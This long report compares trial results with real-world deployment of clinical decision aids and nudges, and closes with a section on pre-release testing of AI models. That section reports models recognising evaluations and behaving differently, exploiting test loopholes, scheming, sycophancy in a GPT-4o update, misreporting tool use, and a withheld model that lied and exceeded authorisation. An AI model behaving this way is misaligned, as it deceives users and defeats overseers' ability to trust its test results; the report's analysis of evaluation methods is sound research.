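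Overreliance is the opposite failure, and the same person can make both mistakes. A radiologist may dismiss a false mark on one part of an image and pay too little attention to an unmarked part. Lehman and colleagues found that the same radiologists had lower sensitivity with the older software than without it, which is consistent with overreliance. At Stanford, 48% of endoscopists thought the software had made them concentrate more on exposing the bowel wall. But when asked to explain the null result, those with high detection rates were more likely than their colleagues to suspect that people had relaxed. Without measurements of how much of the bowel wall was exposed, these impressions can't establish whether the software made endoscopists more or less careful.

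Being observed can also change how endoscopists behave, but this doesn't always favour the aid. If they take extra care with every patient because they are being watched, unaided detection rises and the software has less to add. Observation inflates the measured benefit only if it makes endoscopists more careful with the software than without it. That is possible when they know whether the software is on and hope it will succeed.

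### Different questions and biased answers

Much of the disagreement over the older mammography software arises because the two kinds of study made different comparisons. In the Kenyan clinics and with coding agents, they measured different outcomes. Better statistics would not remove disagreements like these.

Developers who test their own tools often choose the question, and even an honest choice can favor the product. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't show whether a warning came in time. GitHub's researchers chose a task that required no knowledge of existing code. But a developer's involvement doesn't make a result wrong. Employees of the manufacturer helped run the German mammography study, and its result is consistent with the Swedish trial's.

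Bias best explains the gap between the kidney-alert studies, because the Pittsburgh alert could add mild cases to the group whose death rate the researchers measured. Researchers avoided this problem in the remote-nurse programme by applying the same risk threshold at hospitals with and without the programme. Trials can also be biased, for example by the weakened control groups that the Polish study pointed to in polyp detection.

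### When a useful prediction looks wrong

A polyp is there whether or not the software marks it, and a pathologist can confirm it after the doctor removes it. Predictions of future illness are harder to check, because doctors who act on a correct prediction may prevent the illness. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

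Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) applies the term to fields from medicine to bank lending. Acting on such a prediction can make it less likely to come true (self-defeating) or more likely (self-fulfilling).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would fall ill without treatment. A tool flags 80 of those 100, along with 100 patients who would have stayed well. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the illnesses in that group.

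| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and fall ill | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged and stay well | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged and fall ill | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged and stay well | 800 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 80 / 100 = 80% | 40 / 60 = 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 180 = 44% | 40 / 180 = 22% |

The tool made the same predictions in both columns, and in the second it prevented 40 illnesses. Yet an evaluator who had only the second column would conclude that it missed a third of cases and that nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. Specificity also falls, from 89% to 85%. The only unchanged measure is the share of unflagged patients who remain well (98%), because the tool didn't change their care.

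More generally, if s is the true sensitivity and e is the share of flagged illnesses that treatment prevents:

measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (1 − se)

measured positive predictive value = true positive predictive value × (1 − e)

As e approaches 1, both measures approach zero. A tool that led doctors to prevent every illness it predicted would appear wrong every time.

Retraining a model on such data can make it worse, because it learns that patients like those it flagged seldom fall ill. It then gives similar patients lower scores, and doctors may stop treating them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which this kind of naive updating degraded a model. Other models trained on the same records can also degrade. In Mount Sinai's announcement of a simulation study of this problem, Dr. Vaid, one of the researchers, recommends that hospitals keep track of which patients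 a model's predictions have affected.

Successful treatment can't explain much of the Epic model's low AUC at Michigan, although van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that it could help explain such results. If the model's true sensitivity had been 80%, treatment would have had to prevent about 88% of the flagged cases to lower the measured sensitivity to 33%. Total sepsis cases would then have fallen by about 70%, and no known sepsis alert has an effect anywhere near that size.

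### Recovering the true accuracy

The cleanest solution is to hide the tool's output for a random group of patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains that the untreated control group of a randomised trial gives an unbiased measure of accuracy. If the hospital in the example hid the flags for 500 patients, 50 of them would fall ill and the tool would have flagged 40 of those, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. Including the 500 patients whose flags were shown would lower the figure to 75%.

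Pooling treated and untreated patients can even lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. A model that gives high scores to the patients whom treatment helps most looks worse than it is, because treatment prevents the most illness among them. Chen and colleagues propose still using the treated patients, but reweighting them to resemble those who would or would not have fallen ill without treatment.

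Hospitals may be unwilling to keep hiding a tool that has become part of normal care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) instead adds prevented cases back into the count. In the example, 60 patients fell ill and treatment prevented another 40 cases. The tool missed 20 of these 100 patients, so its sensitivity is 1 − 20 / (60 + 40) = 80%. It flagged 180 patients, including 40 who fell ill and 40 whose illness was prevented, so its positive predictive value is (40 + 40) / 180 = 44%.

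The method tracked the true figures closely in simulations, but someone has to estimate the 40 prevented cases first. That requires knowing how much the tool changed treatment and how well the treatment works, with no hidden confounding. The corrected accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the tool prevented any cases, because the calculation assumes it did. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's model updates its score every 15 minutes.

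### When a harmful prediction looks right

Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous, because the harm they cause makes them look more accurate. In van Amsterdam's main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

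Suppose, for illustration, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second. The AUC, with ties counted as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though 20 more patients die within six months.

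Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without extreme treatment effects, and that high accuracy on past records does not prevent it. They also show how to interpret a change in AUC in a simplified setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. If doctors used to treat no one and now treat high-risk patients, a falling AUC means the tool helped and a rising AUC means it did harm. If they used to treat everyone and now treat only high-risk patients, the reverse is true. They do not recommend this as a routine test, and real hospitals rarely have such simple policies.

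Van Amsterdam and colleagues' result about calibration is just as much a problem for ordinary monitoring. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. If that remains true after doctors start acting on the predictions, their actions can't have changed the outcome. The researchers conclude that such a model is "not useful" for treatment decisions. That is slightly too strong, because doctors could still use it to spare patients the side effects of a treatment that doesn't help them.

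Retraining can entrench the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model for deciding who gets ECMO, a machine that supplies the blood with oxygen when the lungs fail. The model gives certain transplant recipients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital's cutoff is 10%, so they don't get the machine and they die. Retrained on those deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance, and nobody would notice if better machines had since made treatment worthwhile.

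Doctors who treat severe brain injuries face this problem in practice. If a test suggests a poor outlook, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the test. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* acknowledges that this bias is hard to remove completely, even in a study that tries to account for it. None of the main cases in the table is a clear example, partly because most of those aids prompt users to do more, not less, for the people flagged.

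### Checks for deciding which study to trust

- Test whether the estimates differ before explaining why. For polyp software as a whole, the gap between trials and routine use is within the range of chance. For GI Genius alone it is slightly outside that range, so only there does the evidence call for an explanation, and the weak studies behind the routine figure are a good place to start.
- Match the comparison to the decision. A breast-screening programme that wants to replace one of its two readers should give more weight to the British trial of the older software than to the American data. A clinic with single readers should do the opposite.
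- Count outcomes among everyone, not only those with a diagnosis. In Pittsburgh, deaths among all patients fell by much less than the reported benefit implied. The Saudi sepsis trial avoided this problem by counting deaths among all ward patients.
- Look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. The Welsh kidney study found no effect of alerts on new cancer diagnoses, which makes its main result more credible. If the alerts had appeared to prevent cancer, the method would have been at fault.
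- Check that decisions changed enough to explain the outcome. In Wilson's kidney trial, alerts changed treatment too little to account easily for the extra deaths at the two smaller hospitals. That is a reason to doubt a surprising subgroup result even in a good trial.
- Find out how the sites joined. The first ten energy-letter trials were sound, but the utilities had volunteered, and a random sample would have predicted the later savings better.
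- Compare the control group with people who have never used the aid. A trial that began after the software arrived at the Polish centres would have had no way to detect the fall in unaided detection.
- If accuracy has dropped, find out whether people followed the advice and whether the illness became less common. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring the first, because a tool whose advice doctors usually follow may look inaccurate as a result of its own success. After hospitals introduced Epic's second sepsis model, the rate of sepsis did not noticeably change, so prevention is unlikely to account for many of its false alarms.

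## How often the two kinds of study disagree

Systematic comparisons are a better guide to how often the two kinds of study disagree than the cases described so far, because they collect pairs of studies whether or not the results agree. Most of the cases above became well known when two studies conflicted, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Most systematic comparisons cover drugs, where trials and observational studies agree in roughly three pairs out of four. There is much less evidence on decision aids, and not enough to give a comparable figure.

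### What a list of famous cases leaves out

Suppose 50 aids each have a trial and a large deployment study, and the results conflict for five of them. If people write about four of the five conflicts but only four of the 45 agreements, a reader will hear of eight aids, and half of them will have conflicting results, although the true rate is 10%. Breast-screening AI, whose trial and deployment study agree, probably gets some of its attention because the older software disappointed.

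Most aids never get both kinds of study. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, reviewed 106 randomised trials of aids built into patient records. The main result was positive in 65 (61%), but only three reports mentioned any continuing check on the aid's performance. Some hospitals may have monitored their aids without reporting it, but follow-up seems to be rare.

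Aids that get both kinds of study are an unusual group because hospitals are more likely to adopt an aid after a good trial result than after a bad one. Some good results are partly luck, so a later study will tend to find a smaller effect, even if nothing about the aid or its users has changed.

### Averages over thousands of studies

The broadest comparison comes from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) covers 47 reviews that compared trials with observational studies of the same question. Together these reviews included 2,869 trials and 3,924 observational studies. In the 34 reviews with usable data, the ratio of the trials' effect estimate to the observational one averaged 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15). The 2014 edition had the same average with a wider interval, 0.96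 to 1.22.

Individual pairs can disagree even when the average is close to 1. If one observational study doubles the true ratio and another halves it, the errors cancel. Toews and colleagues estimate that 69% of the variation between reviews was not due to chance, and they rate the certainty of their result as low. Trials and observational studies agreed on average in 23 of the 34 reviews (68%), but each review averages over many studies, which can hide further disagreement.

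The order of the studies may also matter, because researchers who already know a trial's result may, even unintentionally, make choices that bring their own result closer to it. Wang and colleagues' review of 106 pairs cites an analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before any trial of the same treatment. In 16 comparisons, those studies overestimated the treatments' effect on deaths, with a ratio of 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65). The sample is small, but the researchers were in a similar position to a hospital that has deployment data and no trial.

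### Copying drug trials with insurance records

RCT-DUPLICATE, the project whose pairs Heyard and colleagues reanalysed, tried to prevent such choices. The team selected 32 drug trials and wrote a protocol for copying each one with American insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). They registered each protocol before comparing outcomes, then matched patients on more than 100 recorded characteristics.

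The matching brought the claims data much closer to the trial result. In a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for heart attacks and similar events was 0.87. (A hazard ratio is like a risk ratio but also accounts for when events happen.) A simple comparison of patients in the claims data gave 0.57, which would have made the drug look more than three times as effective as it did in the trial. After matching, the ratio was 0.82.

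| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closer copies | 16 looser copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion by statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Difference within the range of chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The correlation of 0.82 is less reliable than it looks, because removing one or two unusual pairs moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86, and the team defined "closer copies" only after seeing the results. The other two measures are easier to interpret, although an imprecise study can pass the chance test without providing much evidence of agreement. For example, the team completed two analyses before the trial results came out, and both agreed with the trials. But one trial had an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

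The published results also allow a count of reversals. Two of the 32 database results varied too much between insurers' records to combine. Among the other 30 pairs, six differed by more than chance readily explains, when chance alone would produce one or two:

- In one pair, both results were significant and pointed in opposite directions. A treatment for chronic lung disease reduced flare-ups in the trial (0.85) and appeared to increase them in the claims data (1.13).
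- In two pairs, the trial found a benefit and the claims data showed none.
- In three pairs, the trial found no clear difference between the drug and its comparator, but the claims data favoured the drug. Wang and Schneeweiss count these as agreement, because both results met the trial's standard for showing that the drug was no worse.

The reversal rate is one in 30, or 3% (interval up to 17%), if only significant results in opposite directions count, and 20% (8% to 39%) if all six count. The second figure better reflects what a reversal usually looks like in practice, where something works in one study but not in the other.

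Some of the six may not be true contradictions. In all three pairs where the trial's benefit disappeared or reversed, patients had to stop an existing treatment when they joined the trial, which can make people worse for a while. This is one of the design differences that Heyard and colleagues found to matter.

The team also chose trials that insurance data could plausibly copy, which made agreement more likely. The 106 pairs that Wang and colleagues collected are more varied, although 29 of them come from this project. The correlation between the two results in each pair is lower, at 0.58, but 79% of the pairs differ by no more than chance could explain. In 18 pairs (17%), one study's ratio was more than 1.43 times the other's. The average ratio between the two results was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), so the observational results were not consistently too high or too low.

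Careful study design can determine whether a conflict appears. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish registry study that agreed with the IDEAL trial when the analysts copied the trial's design. Conventional analyses of the same question introduced bias over who survived long enough to be counted, and they reversed the result.

### Why drugs are the easier case

Wang and colleagues left out behavioural interventions because they are complex, depend on their setting and are hard to measure in routine use. Decision aids have the same problems. A drug has roughly the same chemical effect in any clinic, but an aid works only if someone uses it. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* that low uptake is one reason such systems often fail to improve the outcomes they target.

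Use of CV Wizard, a tool that reminds clinicians about patients' heart risks, varied widely between settings. The American Council on Science and Health describes a trial of it in 70 community health centres, 42 of which got the tool. Staff at the institution that developed it had used it 80% of the time, but staff at the community centres used it in about 20% of visits, and it didn't reduce patients' overall risk. One reason was that the alerts often went to the assistants who take patients to the examination room instead of the clinicians who could change the treatment.

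If each use of the tool brings the same benefit, a fall in use from 80% to 20% cuts its average benefit by three-quarters. Even a flawless trial at the original institution could have predicted the wrong result. High-risk patients improved more than the control group when staff opened their alerts, but staff chose which alerts to open, so that comparison is confounded.

Confounding is probably also harder to remove from studies of aids than from studies of drugs. Insurance claims record which drug a pharmacist dispensed, but hospital records may not show whether a doctor read an alert. Of the 32 drug trials, 21 compared a drug with another active drug, and patients who take one of two similar drugs tend to resemble those who take the other. Deployment studies of aids usually compare care with the aid to care without it, often in different years. An aid can also change which patients have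 a diagnosis on record, as the kidney alerts probably did.

For these reasons, trials and deployment studies of decision aids probably agree less often than the drug studies do, but we can't estimate how much less from the drug data.

### How much trials of decision aids vary

The results of decision aid trials vary widely, even before any comparison with routine use. Kwan and colleagues estimated that chance could not account for 76% of the variation between the results of their 122 trials. The average gain in recommended care was 5.8 percentage points, with gains of 7.1 points in documentation and 4.4 in prescribing. Trials in children's care and trials where few patients had been getting the recommended care reported much larger gains than others, but neither feature explained the variation between trials.

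For clinical endpoints, the median gain was 0.3 points, and the middle half of the trials ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.9. At least a quarter of the trials therefore found that slightly fewer patients reached the target with the aid.

Trial results also seem to depend on who runs the trial. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials, most of them randomised, and counted a trial as a success if at least half of its measured outcomes improved significantly. By that standard, aids improved clinicians' performance in 74% of trials whose authors had developed the software and 28% of the rest.

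The two groups of trials tested different aids, and at most 28 trials had no developer among the authors, so Garg's comparison doesn't show that most successful aids fail once outsiders test them. Developers may have built better tools or worked in hospitals that suited them. They can also train the staff and fix faults during the trial, a real advantage that another hospital wouldn't have. But they have more reason to choose flattering outcomes and to leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but the gap is large enough to make an independent trial worth much more than a second one from the developer.

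Like the kidney and sepsis trials, these studies found less effect on patients. Only seven (13%) of the 52 trials that measured patient outcomes reported an improvement.

### Nudges in journals and in government

The best measurement of how much effects shrink comes from studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to decide. Many nudges, such as a letter reminding people to join a savings plan, resemble the home energy reports. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with all the eligible trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies.

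In trials published in journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points. In the government trials, which covered 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points. The starting rates differed, but the relative increases also differed widely, at 33.4% and 8.0%. Both sets of trials were randomised, so the gap can't come from a lack of randomisation, the usual weakness of deployment studies.

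DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly five of the 7.3 points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For instance, academic teams more often spoke to people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

The sample sizes in DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper show how selective publication can have such a large effect. The median academic nudge reached 484 people, and its trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. The standard error in such a trial is about 6.3 / 2.8 = 2.25 points, so a positive estimate is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive estimate will be at least three times the true effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, the average published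 effect will therefore be too high.

The working paper attributes the whole gap to publication bias rather than 70% of it, so the exact share depends on the statistical model. It estimates that a trial without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published. The government units didn't have this problem, because they kept a record of every trial and typically tested each nudge on about 10,000 people.

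Published results had led people to expect effects that were too large. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and others to guess the average effect in the government trials, the median guess was 4 points. Nudge practitioners came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

Selective publication may also inflate the published effects of decision aids. In Kwan's review, smaller trials reported gains 3.7 points higher than larger ones, as we would expect if publication were selective. But small trials may also give staff more support, which could explain the difference. The energy reports suggest a milder decline, with savings at later sites 25% to 34% below Allcott's forecasts from the first ten sites.

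### A heart-failure alert and its rollout

A more direct test is to follow one aid from its trial into routine use. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley 2021) reports a trial of two alerts in 28 primary care clinics of a Colorado health system. Both alerts recommended beta blockers, which help people with a weakened heart live longer. Half the clinics got an alert the researchers had designed with local clinicians, and the other half got a standard version from Epic.

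The tailored alert led to a prescription 15 times out of 106 (14%), and the standard alert 0 times out of 59. The team stopped the trial early when a planned check showed that the standard alert had changed nothing. The health system then gave the tailored alert to all 28 clinics.

In *Sustained Effect of Clinical Decision Support for Heart Failure*, Trinkley, Wright and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for another six months and concluded that the benefit lasted. They report that the tailored alert increased prescribing by 26.1 percentage points compared with the standard one (17.0 to 35.1), close to the 24 points they give for the trial.

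This agreement is weaker than it appears because the analysis includes the trial's own data and no clinic had the standard alert after the switch. The comparison therefore still depends on the same 59 alerts. In clinics that had used the tailored alert from the start, the share of alerts that led to a prescription fell from 14% to 10%. In clinics that switched to it, the share was 8%.

The 26.1-point figure is larger than any of these, apparently because it includes only alerts that clinicians hadn't dismissed. By that measure, the success rate in the original clinics fell by more than half, from 23% (15 of 66) to 10% (13 of 124). Clinicians dismissed fewer alerts than before but didn't write more prescriptions.

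Trinkley and colleagues suggest that most patients who could take the drug had already started it, and that those left had a reason not to. That is plausible, since only one of the 26 patients who triggered alerts in both periods got a prescription in the second. The new data are consistent with an alert that still works but has less effect once most suitable patients are on the drug, though they don't independently confirm the trial.

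### Rates the evidence can support

| | Drugs | Nudges and decision aids |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the range of chance | 75% to 79% of pairs, and 87% to 88% when the designs match closely | No defensible figure |
| Full reversal | 3% if both results must be significant in opposite directions, 20% on the looser count | No defensible figure |
| Shrinkage | None on average | Nudges about four to six times smaller in government trials; no general figure for decision aids |

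The right-hand column is mostly empty because Kwan's review and the review of 106 trials by Chen, Wilson and colleagues both left out observational studies. They can't show how many decision aids have both kinds of evidence, or how often the results match. The same gap exists for clinical AI, where a count would have to include the tools whose results agreed and attracted no attention.

The benefit of a decision aid probably shrinks in deployment much more often than it reverses. Selective publication, falling use and unrepresentative sites all make the effect smaller in deployment than in trials without making it harmful, and an aid that people ignore will usually have no effect. This is a judgement based on these mechanisms and on neighbouring fields, so a percentage would be misleading.

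To reliably estimate how often the two kinds of study disagree, researchers would need a register that lists aids before anyone knows their results and follows them all into routine use. The nudge units came close by recording every trial they ran, and their average effect was about a sixth of the average in published trials.

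## What this means for testing AI before release

AI developers test each new model partly to decide whether to release it. There seems to be no register that tracks models from those tests into use, but OpenAI has published evidence from before and after several releases. One update did well in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. OpenAI also forecast how often later models would misbehave. Most forecasts were within a factor of five of the observed rate, but one was too low by a factor of 21. Many of these tests examine what a model does by itself, so they cover more than decision aids.

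### What developers test

Most tests before release are closer to retrospective validation than to a randomised trial. A capability benchmark is a set of problems with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics or programming. An evaluator scores the model's output, and nobody acts on it. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that even a correct answer can take so much checking that it saves no work, which a benchmark can't detect.

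Benchmarks can also be too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

To test for harmful or deceptive behaviour, evaluators put a model in a prepared situation, such as a coding task with no honest solution, and record what it does. These tests resemble a reader study in which the model is the reader. In red-teaming, experts try to get past a model's safeguards. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often users will run into it. Even if all their attacks fail, another expert may succeed.

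Some evaluators run randomised trials. To learn whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, they can randomly assign people to attempt a laboratory task with or without the model. The task has to be a harmless substitute, so the result is a surrogate outcome. Developers also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. A/B tests have the strongest design of these methods for measuring effects on users, but their value depends on what the developer measures.

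### Old problems and new ones

Unrepresentative tasks are a problem here too. Developers often test a model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are useful for finding faults but poor for predicting how common those faults will be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether OpenAI's tests of this kind had predicted which types of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among types whose rate changed by at least half, the tests correctly predicted the direction in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as guessing would.

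An average can hide failures even when the test cases are realistic. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction model on 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes. The model's output barely changed when they encoded the same information differently. But its AUC differed by 0.26 between demographic groups, and moving the decision threshold changed the result for up to 49% of patients.

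Users change as well. By 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI had not made this a focus of its testing. Developers also still control most of the evidence about their own products. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

AI developers can avoid confounding more easily than hospitals can. A developer can run two models on the same conversation and compare the replies, whereas a doctor can't try two treatments on the same patient from the same starting point. Developers can also randomly assign users to the old or new version, and they have enough users to measure common behaviour precisely.

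A newer problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, both for this reason and because models more often exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. This adds to what researchers call the evaluation gap, the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in use.

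Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seem to explain much of this, and a model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently during one. Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes) gave more worrying results. The model's written reasoning referred to an evaluation in 26.8% of those tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

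Good results are also hard to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test.

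Frequent updates are a second difficulty. Hospital software changes too, but OpenAI made five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Test results may therefore apply to a version that most people no longer use.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests had liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response.

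By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B tests counted things like thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also begun using as a reward in training the update. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so using the ratings for both training and testing made them a worse surrogate for helpfulness.

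The tests and the later evidence don't strictly contradict each other, because users can like a model that flatters them. The mistake was to assume that a model users like is good for them. OpenAI's account doesn't give a rate of sycophancy before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

OpenAI has since said that experts' doubts should count for more, and that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can block a release even when the metrics look good. That seems right, but the case is weak evidence that experts' hunches are reliable, because nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about a model that then caused no trouble.

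### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have since tested a way to predict misbehaviour before release:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
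4. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

Using the same checks before and after release avoids the problem that arose with Epic's sepsis model, where the vendor and outside evaluators defined sepsis differently. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For three of the models, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

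That correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast of no change could also correlate well with the results. The team compared its method with that forecast for GPT-5.4. The method was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The data did not support the team's hypothesis that its method would beat the no-change forecast, which was one of three hypotheses it had registered in advance.

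The method did better on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, it beat the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 such cases. It also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's difficult prompts. Developers care most about these large changes, but nobody knows before release which kinds of misbehaviour will change that much.

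The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. To find out why, the team ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. They concluded that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has fixed the likely main cause, but only forecasts for later models can test that.

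The team finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but after the model's release, and it had changed its method in the meantime. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The study therefore provides good evidence that such forecasting is possible, but not yet a record of successful predictions.

Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

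### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release it, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

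In early 2025 OpenAI used tests for deception mostly to track progress, and seldom to block a launch. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such tests now influence launches, but nobody can check whether it was correct, just as courts can't check whether they were right to detain a defendant. If developers release only models that pass, deployment data can reveal models that should have failed, but there will be no such data on models that were wrongly held back.

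Selection also flatters the released models, since some will have passed partly by luck.

### What a passed test is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often bad systems also pass. Suppose that 70% of the systems a developer tests would be acceptable in use, and that the test passes 90% of those and 30% of the others. These figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. Of 1,000 systems, 630 acceptable ones and 90 unacceptable ones would pass, so the chance that a system that passed is acceptable is

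630 / (630 + 90) = 87.5%

This is the formula for positive predictive value, applied to systems instead of patients. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions, still with 90% of acceptable systems passing:

| Unacceptable systems that pass | If 50% are acceptable before testing | If 70% are | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 30% | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| 70% | 56% | 75% | 92% |
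| 90% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The test in the bottom row is useless because good and bad systems pass equally often. If bad systems learn to recognise a test and behave well during it, their pass rate moves closer to that of good systems, as in the bottom row, even though the test has not changed.

A second test with the same pass rates would raise the 87.5% to about 95% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but it would add nothing if both tests passed the same bad systems. OpenAI's offline tests and A/B tests of GPT-4o were close to the second case, since neither measured sycophancy.

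Developers can estimate how often bad models pass testing by deliberately training some bad models and testing them. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the estimate could be too low.

### Adjusting a promising result

For a measured benefit, the main danger is expecting too much. A standard correction shrinks the result towards zero, and shrinks it more when the trial is imprecise:

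expected effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the trial's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects of similar aids. The formula assumes these effects average zero. Suppose a trial of an AI assistant finds a 20% time saving with a standard error of 8 percentage points, and τ is 10 points. The expected saving is then 20% × 100 / (100 + 64), or about 12%.

A particular workplace may also differ from the average. If savings vary between workplaces with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% range for a new workplace runs from a loss of about 3.5% to a saving of 28%, with about a 6% chance that the assistant slows people down. If people there use it half as often as in the trial, the expected saving halves to 6%.

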